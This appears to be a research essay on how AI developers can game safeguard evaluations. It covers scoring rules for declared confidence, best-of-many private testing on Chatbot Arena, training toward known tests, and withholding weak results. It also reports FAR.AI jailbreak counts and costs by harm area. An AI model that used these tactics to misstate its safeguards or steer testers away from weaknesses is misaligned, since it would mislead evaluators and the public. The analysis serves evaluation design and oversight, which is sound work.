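Examiners have tried proper scoring on thousands of students. In 1965 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that tests should measure how sure students are of their answers. "Partial knowledge exists", de Finetti wrote, in a passage that Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, quote, and detecting it is "necessary and feasible". In the 1990s Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), put a simple version into regular use. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes the scheme, now usually called certainty-based marking. Students attach a certainty level to each answer and receive these marks:

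| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains a student one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the student's chance of being right is above two thirds. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark or loses four, so that chance must be above 80%. Like the rule 2*sr* − *r*², the scheme rewards students both for knowing the answers and for judging accurately how well they know them.

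*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports results from 17 medical exams at UCL, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. The students had practised with this marking scheme beforehand. On most exams, the percentage of right answers at each certainty level fell in the range where that level was the best choice.

To see how many marks the other students had lost through poor judgement, Gardner-Medwin recalculated their marks as if they had chosen the best confidence level for their actual success rate. Underconfidence was the more common problem, with a correction of more than 2% on 18% of papers, compared with only 3.1% of papers for overconfidence.

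Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* compared 331 students' answers in voluntary exercises and end-of-year exams. It found that students used the top confidence level more cautiously in the exams, where the marks counted. Some students may have underestimated themselves, but this difference makes risk aversion a more likely explanation for their caution.

The declarations also made the 17 exams more informative. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was 92.4% for the certainty-based marks and 88.7% for a plain count of right answers. Gardner-Medwin also compared each student's marks on odd- and even-numbered questions. In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who fails, the correlation between the two sets was 0.43 with the plain count and 0.56 with certainty-based marks. An evaluator deciding whether a safeguard is good enough might hope for a similar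 benefit.

Students also respond to badly designed rules. Gardner-Medwin describes a similar scheme that deducts 1, 2 or 3 marks for wrong answers. A student with a 60% chance of being right then expects 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 marks at the three levels. The top level is the best choice for any chance above one half, and below that the student should leave the question blank, which is the same failure as with linear weights. For years, Leclercq and Poumay used a more complicated scheme with 12 values. They found that it encouraged students to game it, for example by declaring 60% for everything, because that gave the most marks for the least risk.

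A company with a legal team and a product to launch would presumably look for such gaps at least as hard as a student does. It would also be scored on only four areas, whereas the student answers 250 questions, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel out. Over four areas, an honest defender's total under 2*sr* − *r*² averages about 2.0, but if the outcomes were independent, luck would typically move it by about 1.0 in either direction. Overclaiming on explosives would lower the defender's average total by 0.16, which it might not notice until after many rounds of testing.

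## What happens when the developer picks or knows the test conditions?

Even if the evaluator fixes the weights and uses a proper scoring rule, the result still depends on the test conditions. A defender can take advantage of this in two ways, both of which carmakers have used with emissions tests. A defender with a finished system can look for conditions that suit it, such as a short time limit or a lenient success criterion, which improves the reported result without changing the safeguards. A defender that knows the conditions earlier can build its safeguards to suit them. Those safeguards get stronger, but only in what the test covers, and something else may get worse as a result.

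If the defender picked a lucky or lenient test, a retest will probably expose it, because a new red team working under the evaluator's own conditions will probably get further. But a retest under the same conditions won't expose a defense built for the test, since the new red team will get no further than the last one. To find that weakness, the evaluator has to change what it tests.

### Reporting the best of several results

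The hypothetical defender believes its explosives safeguards have a 0.30 chance of withstanding a red team. If it privately hires three red teams and submits only the best result, its chance of submitting a pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With five red teams, the chance is about 83%. These figures assume that the results are independent. If every red team would find the same jailbreak, hiring more of them doesn't improve the defender's chance.

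The same thing happens with numerical scores. Suppose luck moves each score around its true value along a bell curve. The best of several scores then lies above the true value by the following amount on average:

| Number of private tests | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tests. An evaluator can roughly correct for the excess if it knows how many tests the defender ran, but not if it sees only a single score.

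Developers usually test several variants of a system, and some variants really are better than others. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and *σ* the standard deviation of the luck in each test. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, the best of ten scores exceeds the average by about 1.54 × √(*τ*² + *σ*²), and a share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of that excess comes from true quality. If *τ* and *σ* are both 10 points, the top variant scores about 22 points above the average variant, and about 11 of those points would remain on a retest.

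### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI concerns chatbot quality, not safeguards. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

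"The Leaderboard Illusion" sampled contests from January to March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under false names. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for image tasks was included.

Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models rated between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

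Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company benefits from this noise when it picks its best result. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

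Estimates of the gain from testing many variants differ widely. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Part of the disagreement is probably about whether to count real differences in quality between variants, since Arena regards finding the best variant as a legitimate use of the leaderboard. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more than luck alone would produce in the test with identical copies, so the simulated variants presumably differed in quality too. Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which makes sense if its simulated models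 received more votes than Cohere's did.

Arena also says the bias fades to zero as new votes come in. If Arena pools old and new votes, doubling the number of votes halves the bias. But a company that advertises its rating on release day would be quoting it when the bias is largest. Arena promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules, with a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

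Companies can also choose which version of a model to enter. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operator later said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025). This prevents a company from advertising one model with another's score, but the company can still test ten variants and release the one that scored highest.

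Safeguard tests are probably more vulnerable to this kind of selection than chatbot ratings, because a rating can draw on thousands of votes, while a safeguard test may produce a single pass or fail from one red team. The simplest protection is a new test of the final version by a red team that the defender didn't pick, with the result counted whether the safeguard passes or fails.

### A contest that let defenders abstain

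Published defences have often done far worse against independent testers who adapt to them than in their developers' own tests. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest in which outsiders would attack the defences. Defenders would submit programs that tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles, and attackers would try to fool the programs with any picture that human judges unanimously recognised as one or the other.

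*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which programs would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. One wrong answer would break a defence, but abstaining never would. Attackers would get each program's full code, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

Without a further rule, a program that always abstains would be the best defence. The organisers therefore required each program to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly. A defender could still abstain on every attack, but only if its program could tell attacks from ordinary pictures, which would be a real achievement. Keeping the set private made it harder to build a program that recognised those pictures and abstained on everything else. Brown and colleagues also reserved the right to run extra tests to catch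 such programs.

A similar floor could limit strategic underexposure, but a floor on total coverage can still leave one area mostly untested. Suppose the four areas have equal numbers of harmful requests, and an evaluator lets the hypothetical defender choose which requests to exclude as long as the test covers 80% of the total. The defender can then exclude a fifth of all requests, which is enough to remove four fifths of the explosives requests. A separate floor for each area would prevent this.

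Excluding a request from a test also differs from abstaining in the contest. A program that abstains on a picture avoids a mistake. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is refusing to answer, and the matching floor would be a minimum share of harmless requests it must answer. But when a developer leaves explosives out of a test, the released model still responds to questions about explosives, so the exclusion protects only the developer's score.

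The contest apparently never started. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks that everyone knew in advance. Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would stop these attacks but fail against others. To show how easy this was, they wrote a defence in a few lines of code that stopped two of the three. In December 2019 a team submitted a defence that scored 100% against all the warm-up attacks, and the organisers began to check it and prepare the full contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to its entry in the Good First Issue directory, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The abstention rule therefore never faced attackers competing for the full prizes, and the contest is useful mainly for its design.

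### Building for a known test

A developer can also gain by training a system on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and compared them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from that leaderboard. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

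Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator cares about many tasks but can test only some of them. It announces how it will choose the tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds whichever model it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. If *f*(*θ*) is the performance of model *θ* on task *f*, and *μ*(*f*) is how much that task matters to society, the evaluator wants to maximise

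*U*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) *f*(*θ*),

where the sum runs over all tasks, including those it can't test.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer's score depends only on those tasks, so work on anything else earns nothing. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed list that leaves out any tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society, because a missing task could always be one that calls for a different model.

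The model is about AI capabilities in general, but it also applies to safeguards if each "task" is to withstand attacks in one area. Suppose the evaluator can test biology, chemistry and cyber but has no test for explosives. The defender only has time to raise its chance of withstanding attacks in chemistry from 0.80 to 0.90, or in explosives from 0.30 to 0.60. If it knows which areas the evaluator will test, it picks chemistry, even though the improvement in explosives would be three times as large.

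Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list private, draws one area from it at random and scores only that area. The defender doesn't know whether the list includes explosives. It guesses that the evaluator will draw explosives with probability 0.16 and each of the other areas with probability 0.28. Improving chemistry would add 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.028 to its expected score, and improving explosives would add 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048. The defender therefore improves explosives, even though the evaluator can't test that area.

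This works only while the defender overestimates the evaluator. If it put the chance of an explosives test at 0.04 and the others at 0.32 each, it would go back to chemistry. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most

4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*),

where *π* is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test, and *B* is the most that any task's score can differ between two models. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If all four areas matter equally and *B* is 1, the maximum loss is 0.36 under the defender's original guess and 0.84 under the revised one. These limits are loose, but they show that the evaluator gains most when the developer expects it to test whatever matters.

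Large AI developers may know fairly well what evaluators can test, since some work with the same institutes on every release. Keeping tests private also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. The model also treats society's benefit as a weighted average, so an evaluator worried about attackers who pick the weakest area would want even more work on explosives than the model implies.

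An evaluator can randomise the time limit as well as the area tested. Suppose everyone knows that a red team will have five hours, and the defender's biology safeguards already hold for six. Strengthening them further would not improve the defender's result. If the evaluator instead draws the time limit at random between 0 and 20 hours, safeguards that hold for six hours pass 30% of the time and safeguards that hold for ten pass 50%. Each extra hour, up to 20, improves the defender's chance of passing.

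### What repeated tests reveal

A score from a single random task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages *k* tasks, the variance falls to about *σ*²/*k*, where *σ*² is the variance between tasks. But the developer sees which tasks came up, and over several rounds it learns what the evaluator tends to test.

Truong and colleagues consider a developer that starts out expecting tests to match what matters to society and updates this belief after each round. If there are *N* possible tasks, then after *t* rounds the developer gives what it has seen a weight of

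*kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

and society's loss is at most 4*B* times this weight. With 400 possible tasks and 4 per round, the weight is 9% after ten rounds. With 32 per round, it is 44%. An evaluator with only four areas to choose from would give itself away much sooner: testing one area per round would bring the weight to 50% after four rounds. This is a good reason to vary the attacks, requests and time limits within each area as well.

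The evaluator can counter the leak by changing its tests. Truong and colleagues suggest that it look for gaps through reports of failures after release, audits of its own coverage, and checks of whether different sets of tasks rank models differently. If it renews a fraction *ρ* of its test mix each round, what the developer learned earlier gradually goes out of date. They estimate the long-run cost per round as

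*L*(*k*) = *σ*²/*k* + *k*/(*ρN* + *k*).

The first term is the noise in the score and the second is the harm from leaked information. For *σ* = 0.5 and *N* = 400, the best *k* is about 3.4 if the evaluator renews a tenth of its mix each round and about 4.7 if it renews a fifth. An evaluator that updates its tests faster can therefore reveal more of them. The formula weights noise and leakage equally, but an evaluator deciding whether to allow a release might care more about one than the other.

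Truong and colleagues also ran simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to more than 13,000 exam questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know about only four. With random private tests, a simulated developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result for society. A published list of tasks did worse, however long it was, because every task came from the four skills the evaluator knew about. Over repeated rounds, the losses kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its mix of tasks, but rose and then fell if it did. Because the developers were simulated, the results can't show how much effort a real company would redirect.

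### Uneven safeguards in FAR.AI's tests

Real safeguards are at least as uneven as this theory predicts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI ran in five areas in June and July 2026. For each model, FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set produced 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

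| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

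"Over $14,200" means that the search found no universal jailbreak, and that FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least this much. For both Grok and Gemini, biology costs at least 24 times as much to break as any other area.

FAR.AI had also tested the previous version, Grok 4.3. Between that version and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks from the expert's set fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed about the same or rose in each of the other four areas. One would expect this if SpaceXAI had worked on its biology safeguards and done little about the rest. A general improvement in safety training would probably have reduced the numbers in the other areas too.

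Some of the pattern could come from the measurements. The automated judge missed 20 of the 60 biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, but only 5 of 44 in cyber. If it missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Ten passed the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the judge must have missed a smaller share for some, but the results may still make biology look safer relative to cyber than it is. FAR.AI also tested the two versions two weeks apart and allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers. Longer answers tend to help the attacker, so they don't explain the drop in biology, though they might explain some of the rise elsewhere.

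The fall from 10 to 0 may also overstate the improvement. The ten jailbreaks may have relied on similar techniques, so one fix could have stopped them all. And a jailbreak that worked on 76% of requests against Grok 4.3 and 74% against Grok 4.5 would drop out of the count even though its success rate had barely changed.

Even if SpaceXAI did strengthen its biology safeguards selectively, the numbers don't show why. It may have expected evaluators to concentrate on biology, or it may have judged that a pandemic would be the worst outcome and started there. It can't have been aiming for a high rank on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which did not exist yet. Timm and colleagues say that developers have put the most effort into protecting against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Grok's cyber safeguards did not improve between the two versions. The company's internal test results and plans could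 help settle the question, particularly if they showed that it knew about the other weaknesses and had decided not to fix them.

Now that the leaderboard is public, developers know which five areas FAR.AI tests. They can't easily prepare for each attack, because FAR.AI draws attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations and plans to revise its methods periodically. This random selection resembles the testing that Truong and colleagues recommend, but it covers only the five areas. A developer that cares only about its place on the leaderboard has no reason to work on any other area.

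## Does leaving a safeguard out of scope reveal that it is weak?

Suppose the hypothetical defender publishes its results for biology, chemistry and cyber but doesn't mention explosives. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, give economic arguments for suspecting that the explosives safeguard is weak, rather than assuming that the defender ran out of time. In one of Milgrom's examples, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about a product to be unfavourable.

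### The unravelling argument

Imagine many defenders, each of which has measured its strength, meaning the probability that its explosives safeguards will withstand the test. These strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A defender can publish its measurement or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Readers credit a defender that publishes with its measured strength, and a silent defender with the average strength of everyone they expect to be silent. Each defender wants as much credit as possible.

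If every defender stayed silent, readers would credit each with the average, 0.50, so those above 0.50 would do better by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent defenders falls to 0.25, and everyone between 0.25 and 0.50 has a reason to publish too. The average of the rest is then 0.125, and so on. The hypothetical defender, at 0.30, would stay silent if readers credited silent defenders with 0.50, but would publish once that credit fell to 0.25.

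Readers and defenders can work through these rounds in advance, without waiting for them to play out. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the process ends with everyone publishing, for any distribution of strengths along a continuous range. If all defenders below some level stayed silent, their average would be lower than that level, so those just below it would gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, strategic underexposure would be pointless, because leaving explosives out of scope would earn the same credit as publishing a strength of zero.

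The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Readers can verify what a defender publishes.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers know that the defender has a result.
- Readers assume the worst about a defender that stays silent.

AI developers and their readers probably violate all four assumptions to some degree. If readers couldn't verify anything, for example, every defender would claim a strength of 1 and readers would ignore the claims. Even a genuine result can mislead if the defender ran several private tests and published only the best one.

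### When publishing is costly

Smith presents a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which a firm pays a cost *c* to disclose. Suppose defenders below some cut-off *T* stay silent, so that readers credit them with *T*/2. A defender exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, which means that

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.10, the bottom fifth of defenders stay silent. At 0.50 or more, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from the silence.

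Smith mentions the common criticism that the cost of publishing in this model doesn't depend on how good the firm's news is. For safeguards it probably does, because publishing a weakness shows attackers what to target. If publishing a strength of *x* costs *k*(1 − *x*), so that a perfect safeguard costs nothing to publish, the cut-off is 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*). With *k* = 0.25, the weakest third of defenders stay silent, partly to avoid helping attackers, a reason that an evaluator might agree with. The strongest defenders still publish, however high *k* is.

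The cost of publishing also gives defenders a reason to prefer that none of them publish. Readers in this model are right on average, so the average credit is 0.50 regardless of who publishes. With a fixed cost of 0.10, four fifths of defenders publish, which leaves the average defender with 0.42. Before seeing its result, each defender would therefore rather commit never to publish, but a good result would tempt it to break that commitment.

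### When the defender may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, the manager may not have the information and cannot prove that they lack it.

Let *u* be the chance that a defender has no result for explosives. Defenders without a result have to stay silent, and their safeguards average 0.50. Defenders with a result below the cut-off *T* choose to stay silent, and theirs average *T*/2. They make up a share (1 − *u*)*T* of all defenders, so the average strength of the silent group is

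[*u* × ½ + (1 − *u*)*T* × *T*/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*T*].

A defender exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so this average must equal *T*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*u*(1 − *T*)² = *T*², so *T* = √*u* / (1 + √*u*).

If a quarter of defenders have no result, √*u* is 0.5 and the cut-off is one third. The hypothetical defender, at 0.30, is below the cut-off, so it leaves explosives out and gets a credit of 0.33. This is only slightly more than 0.30, but a defender at 0.05 gets the same credit.

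The square root means that even a small chance of having no result protects many weak defenders:

| Chance of having no result | Cut-off | Share of all defenders that are silent | Share of silent defenders that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

The more likely it is that a defender tested a safeguard, the more readers can infer from its silence about the results. Smith doubts that Dye's model fits company earnings, since a firm would almost always know something about its earnings worth disclosing. The same doubt applies to a large AI developer that has spent years attacking its own models, but less to a start-up with three safety staff, which could more plausibly have never run the test.

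Better safeguards across the industry wouldn't necessarily make developers more forthcoming. Smith shows that if safeguard strengths follow a bell curve, the share of firms that disclose in Dye's model depends on neither the average nor the spread. As the average rises, readers expect more, so the minimum strength that firms are willing to disclose rises too.

### Why a defender might not test

Whether a defender wants to test its explosives safeguards depends on what it can do with a bad result. Suppose a quarter of defenders have no result, so silence earns 0.33. A defender that knows nothing about its safeguards can test them, publish if the result is above 0.33, and otherwise stay silent. This earns about 0.56 on average, so testing is worth about 0.22 minus the cost of the test.

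Now suppose defenders have to publish every result they obtain. Readers then know that a silent defender hasn't tested, and if they think it no weaker than the rest, they estimate its strength at 0.50. A defender that tests also receives an estimate of 0.50 on average, but it has to pay for the test. If a defender already suspects its strength is 0.30, it expects testing to lower readers' estimate by 0.20, so it has a reason not to test even if the test is free. It would probably have much the same reason if a bad result were likely to leak or come out in a lawsuit. Requiring defenders to publish results without requiring them to test can therefore leave everyone knowing less.

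This can't last if some defenders have good reason to expect a strong result. They will test and publish, readers will think worse of defenders that don't, and that will give more defenders a reason to do the same. How far this goes depends on how much a test costs.

Requiring defenders to test every area changes what readers can infer from silence, even if defenders may keep the results private. If everyone complies, every silent defender has a result and has chosen not to show it, so the cut-off falls to zero. This only works if compliance is nearly complete. If 4% of defenders don't test and readers can't tell which ones, the bottom sixth of the others can still stay silent and pass as untested. A cheaper measure might achieve something similar. An outside laboratory could confirm which areas a developer has tested without revealing how it did, so the developer could no longer claim to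 have no result in those areas.

### Do readers assume the worst?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory. One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should show nothing, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

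Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the missing numbers unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. They hid low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high, not because they were confused.

A few trusting readers can do a lot of damage to unravelling. Suppose every defender has a result, but a share *n* of readers credit silence with the overall average of 0.50, while the others reason correctly. If the defender cares about its average credit across all readers, the cut-off solves

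*T* = *n* × ½ + (1 − *n*) × *T*/2, so *T* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

If half of readers are trusting, the bottom third of defenders stay silent, the same share as when a quarter of defenders have no result. If one reader in five is trusting, the bottom sixth stay silent.

Professional evaluators are presumably more suspicious than players in an experiment. But they rarely find out how strong an untested safeguard was, so they seldom get the kind of feedback that made receivers more sceptical. Customers and journalists get even less. Independent tests of the areas developers left out would provide some of this feedback, and would be most useful if the evaluators compared the results with what each developer had published beforehand.

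Smith cites research showing that managers volunteer unfavourable forecasts more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear litigation if they disclose too late. An AI developer might have similar motives for publishing a weakness, so its decision to publish doesn't prove that everything it left out is worse.

### How should a rater mark silence?

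Anyone who rates AI companies must decide how to treat missing information. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the dilemma in a 2026 post about outside risk assessments. If the rater uses its best guess, a company doing worse than that guess benefits from saying nothing. If the rater penalises silence, companies have a reason to disclose, but other people can no longer take the ratings at face value. A company can then tell its staff that the rater doesn't know what is going on, and staff who know the private facts may agree.

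Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, which initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said the low rating made the scorecard seem less credible or usable to them. Google's security may well have been better than the rating suggested. But if AI Lab Watch had guessed generously, Google would have had less reason to disclose more.

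The dilemma arises because some companies are silent for innocent reasons. If unravelling worked perfectly, a harsh mark for silence would also be accurate. Suppose again that a quarter of defenders have no explosives result, and that the rater announces a fixed mark for silence. Defenders with a result publish it if it beats that mark.

| Mark for silence | Defenders with a result that still hide it | True average of all silent defenders | How much the mark is too low |
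|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Bottom third | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Bottom fifth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | Bottom tenth | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Giving a harsher mark to defenders that don't publish results leads more of them to publish, but it also makes the mark less accurate, because a growing share of those still silent have no results to publish. A mark of zero draws out every existing result but is very unfair to defenders that have none.

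Shlegeris thinks it may be possible to persuade people to accept ratings that assume the worst, and that assessors should plausibly try. A rater could also publish two figures, one that counts missing information as zero and one that gives its best guess. Companies would still want to raise the first figure, and readers who care about actual risk could use the second, although journalists would probably report whichever made the better story.

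Another approach is to make disclosure less risky for companies. According to Shlegeris, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Companies then risk less by sharing information, which helps an assessor that wants to describe the overall level of risk. But a company with strong safeguards also gains less from disclosing them, and unravelling starts with those companies.

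### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this dilemma because it rates how much companies disclose, not how safe they are. Researchers check 100 items, on subjects from training data to safeguards, and give a company a point for each item it discloses enough about. The index has had three editions, and the researchers gathered information differently for each.

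| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public information | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presents the rise from 37 to 58 as a sign that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements. But companies could now add new information in their own reports, and each did so for 16.6 items on average. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the rise to this change. The improvement was real because the information became public, but some of that information was easy to provide. For example, several companies clarified that they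 did not use human labour to create training data.

In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies for reports and got only seven, half as many as the year before. They wrote reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The remaining ten got no score, so the ranking didn't penalize them for not reporting. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses.

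Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the others about 25. Companies that agree to take part may be more open anyway, so the 29-point gap may not be due entirely to the reports. Wan and colleagues looked at six items that outsiders can check without the company's help, such as whether it has released its model's weights. Participants averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that the reports accounted for much of the overall difference, although six items and 13 companies are a small sample.

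The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret for the same reason, and also because the researchers had replaced most of the items and made several stricter. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 in a year when it stopped submitting its own report. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, even though both submitted reports in both years. High scores were still possible with the new items, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Some companies also withdrew information they had given before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025.

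A company that disclosed under pressure one year can therefore stop the next. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the 2025 results, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The five Frontier Model Forum members that were scored ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but gain little from high ones. Under full unravelling, each company would instead keep disclosing to distinguish itself from those just below it.

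Companies' stated reasons for silence mostly concern the harm that disclosure could do. Google said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 items. In 2025 the researchers began to award points to a developer that said it lacked a piece of information and named the party that held it, such as a cloud provider. This makes it easier to distinguish developers that don't have the information from those that refuse to share it.

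Companies sometimes disclose their safeguards when asked, despite the drawbacks of disclosure. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models against theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time. Google and Anthropic were among the eight, even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

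Companies disclosed less about whether their safeguards work than about what their models can do. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evidence of how well these worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

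The index measures disclosure, so it can't show whether the companies that withheld this evidence had weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's tests in mid-2026 allow a rough comparison for four companies in the index. Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of effectiveness, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in their newer models. Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had not published such evidence, and FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in their newer models. The two companies that withheld evidence were therefore the two with weaker safeguards, but with only four companies, that match would occur by chance one time in six. FAR.AI also tested different models from the ones the index had covered.

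## What changes when the declaration decides where testers look or whether a model is released?

An evaluator that collects declarations will want to use them, for example to decide where to focus limited testing time or whether to allow a release. Either use can give the defender a reason to misreport, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Steering the testers

Suppose the testers have time for only one area. They ask the hypothetical defender for a probability in each area, test the area with the lowest one, and score that probability with the quadratic rule. An honest defender sends them to explosives and has an expected score of 0.79. If it instead declares 0.95 for biology, which is its honest estimate, and 0.96 for the other three areas, the testers go to biology and its expected score is 0.9525. It has overstated its probability for explosives by 0.66, but the testers won't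 find this out because they don't test that area.

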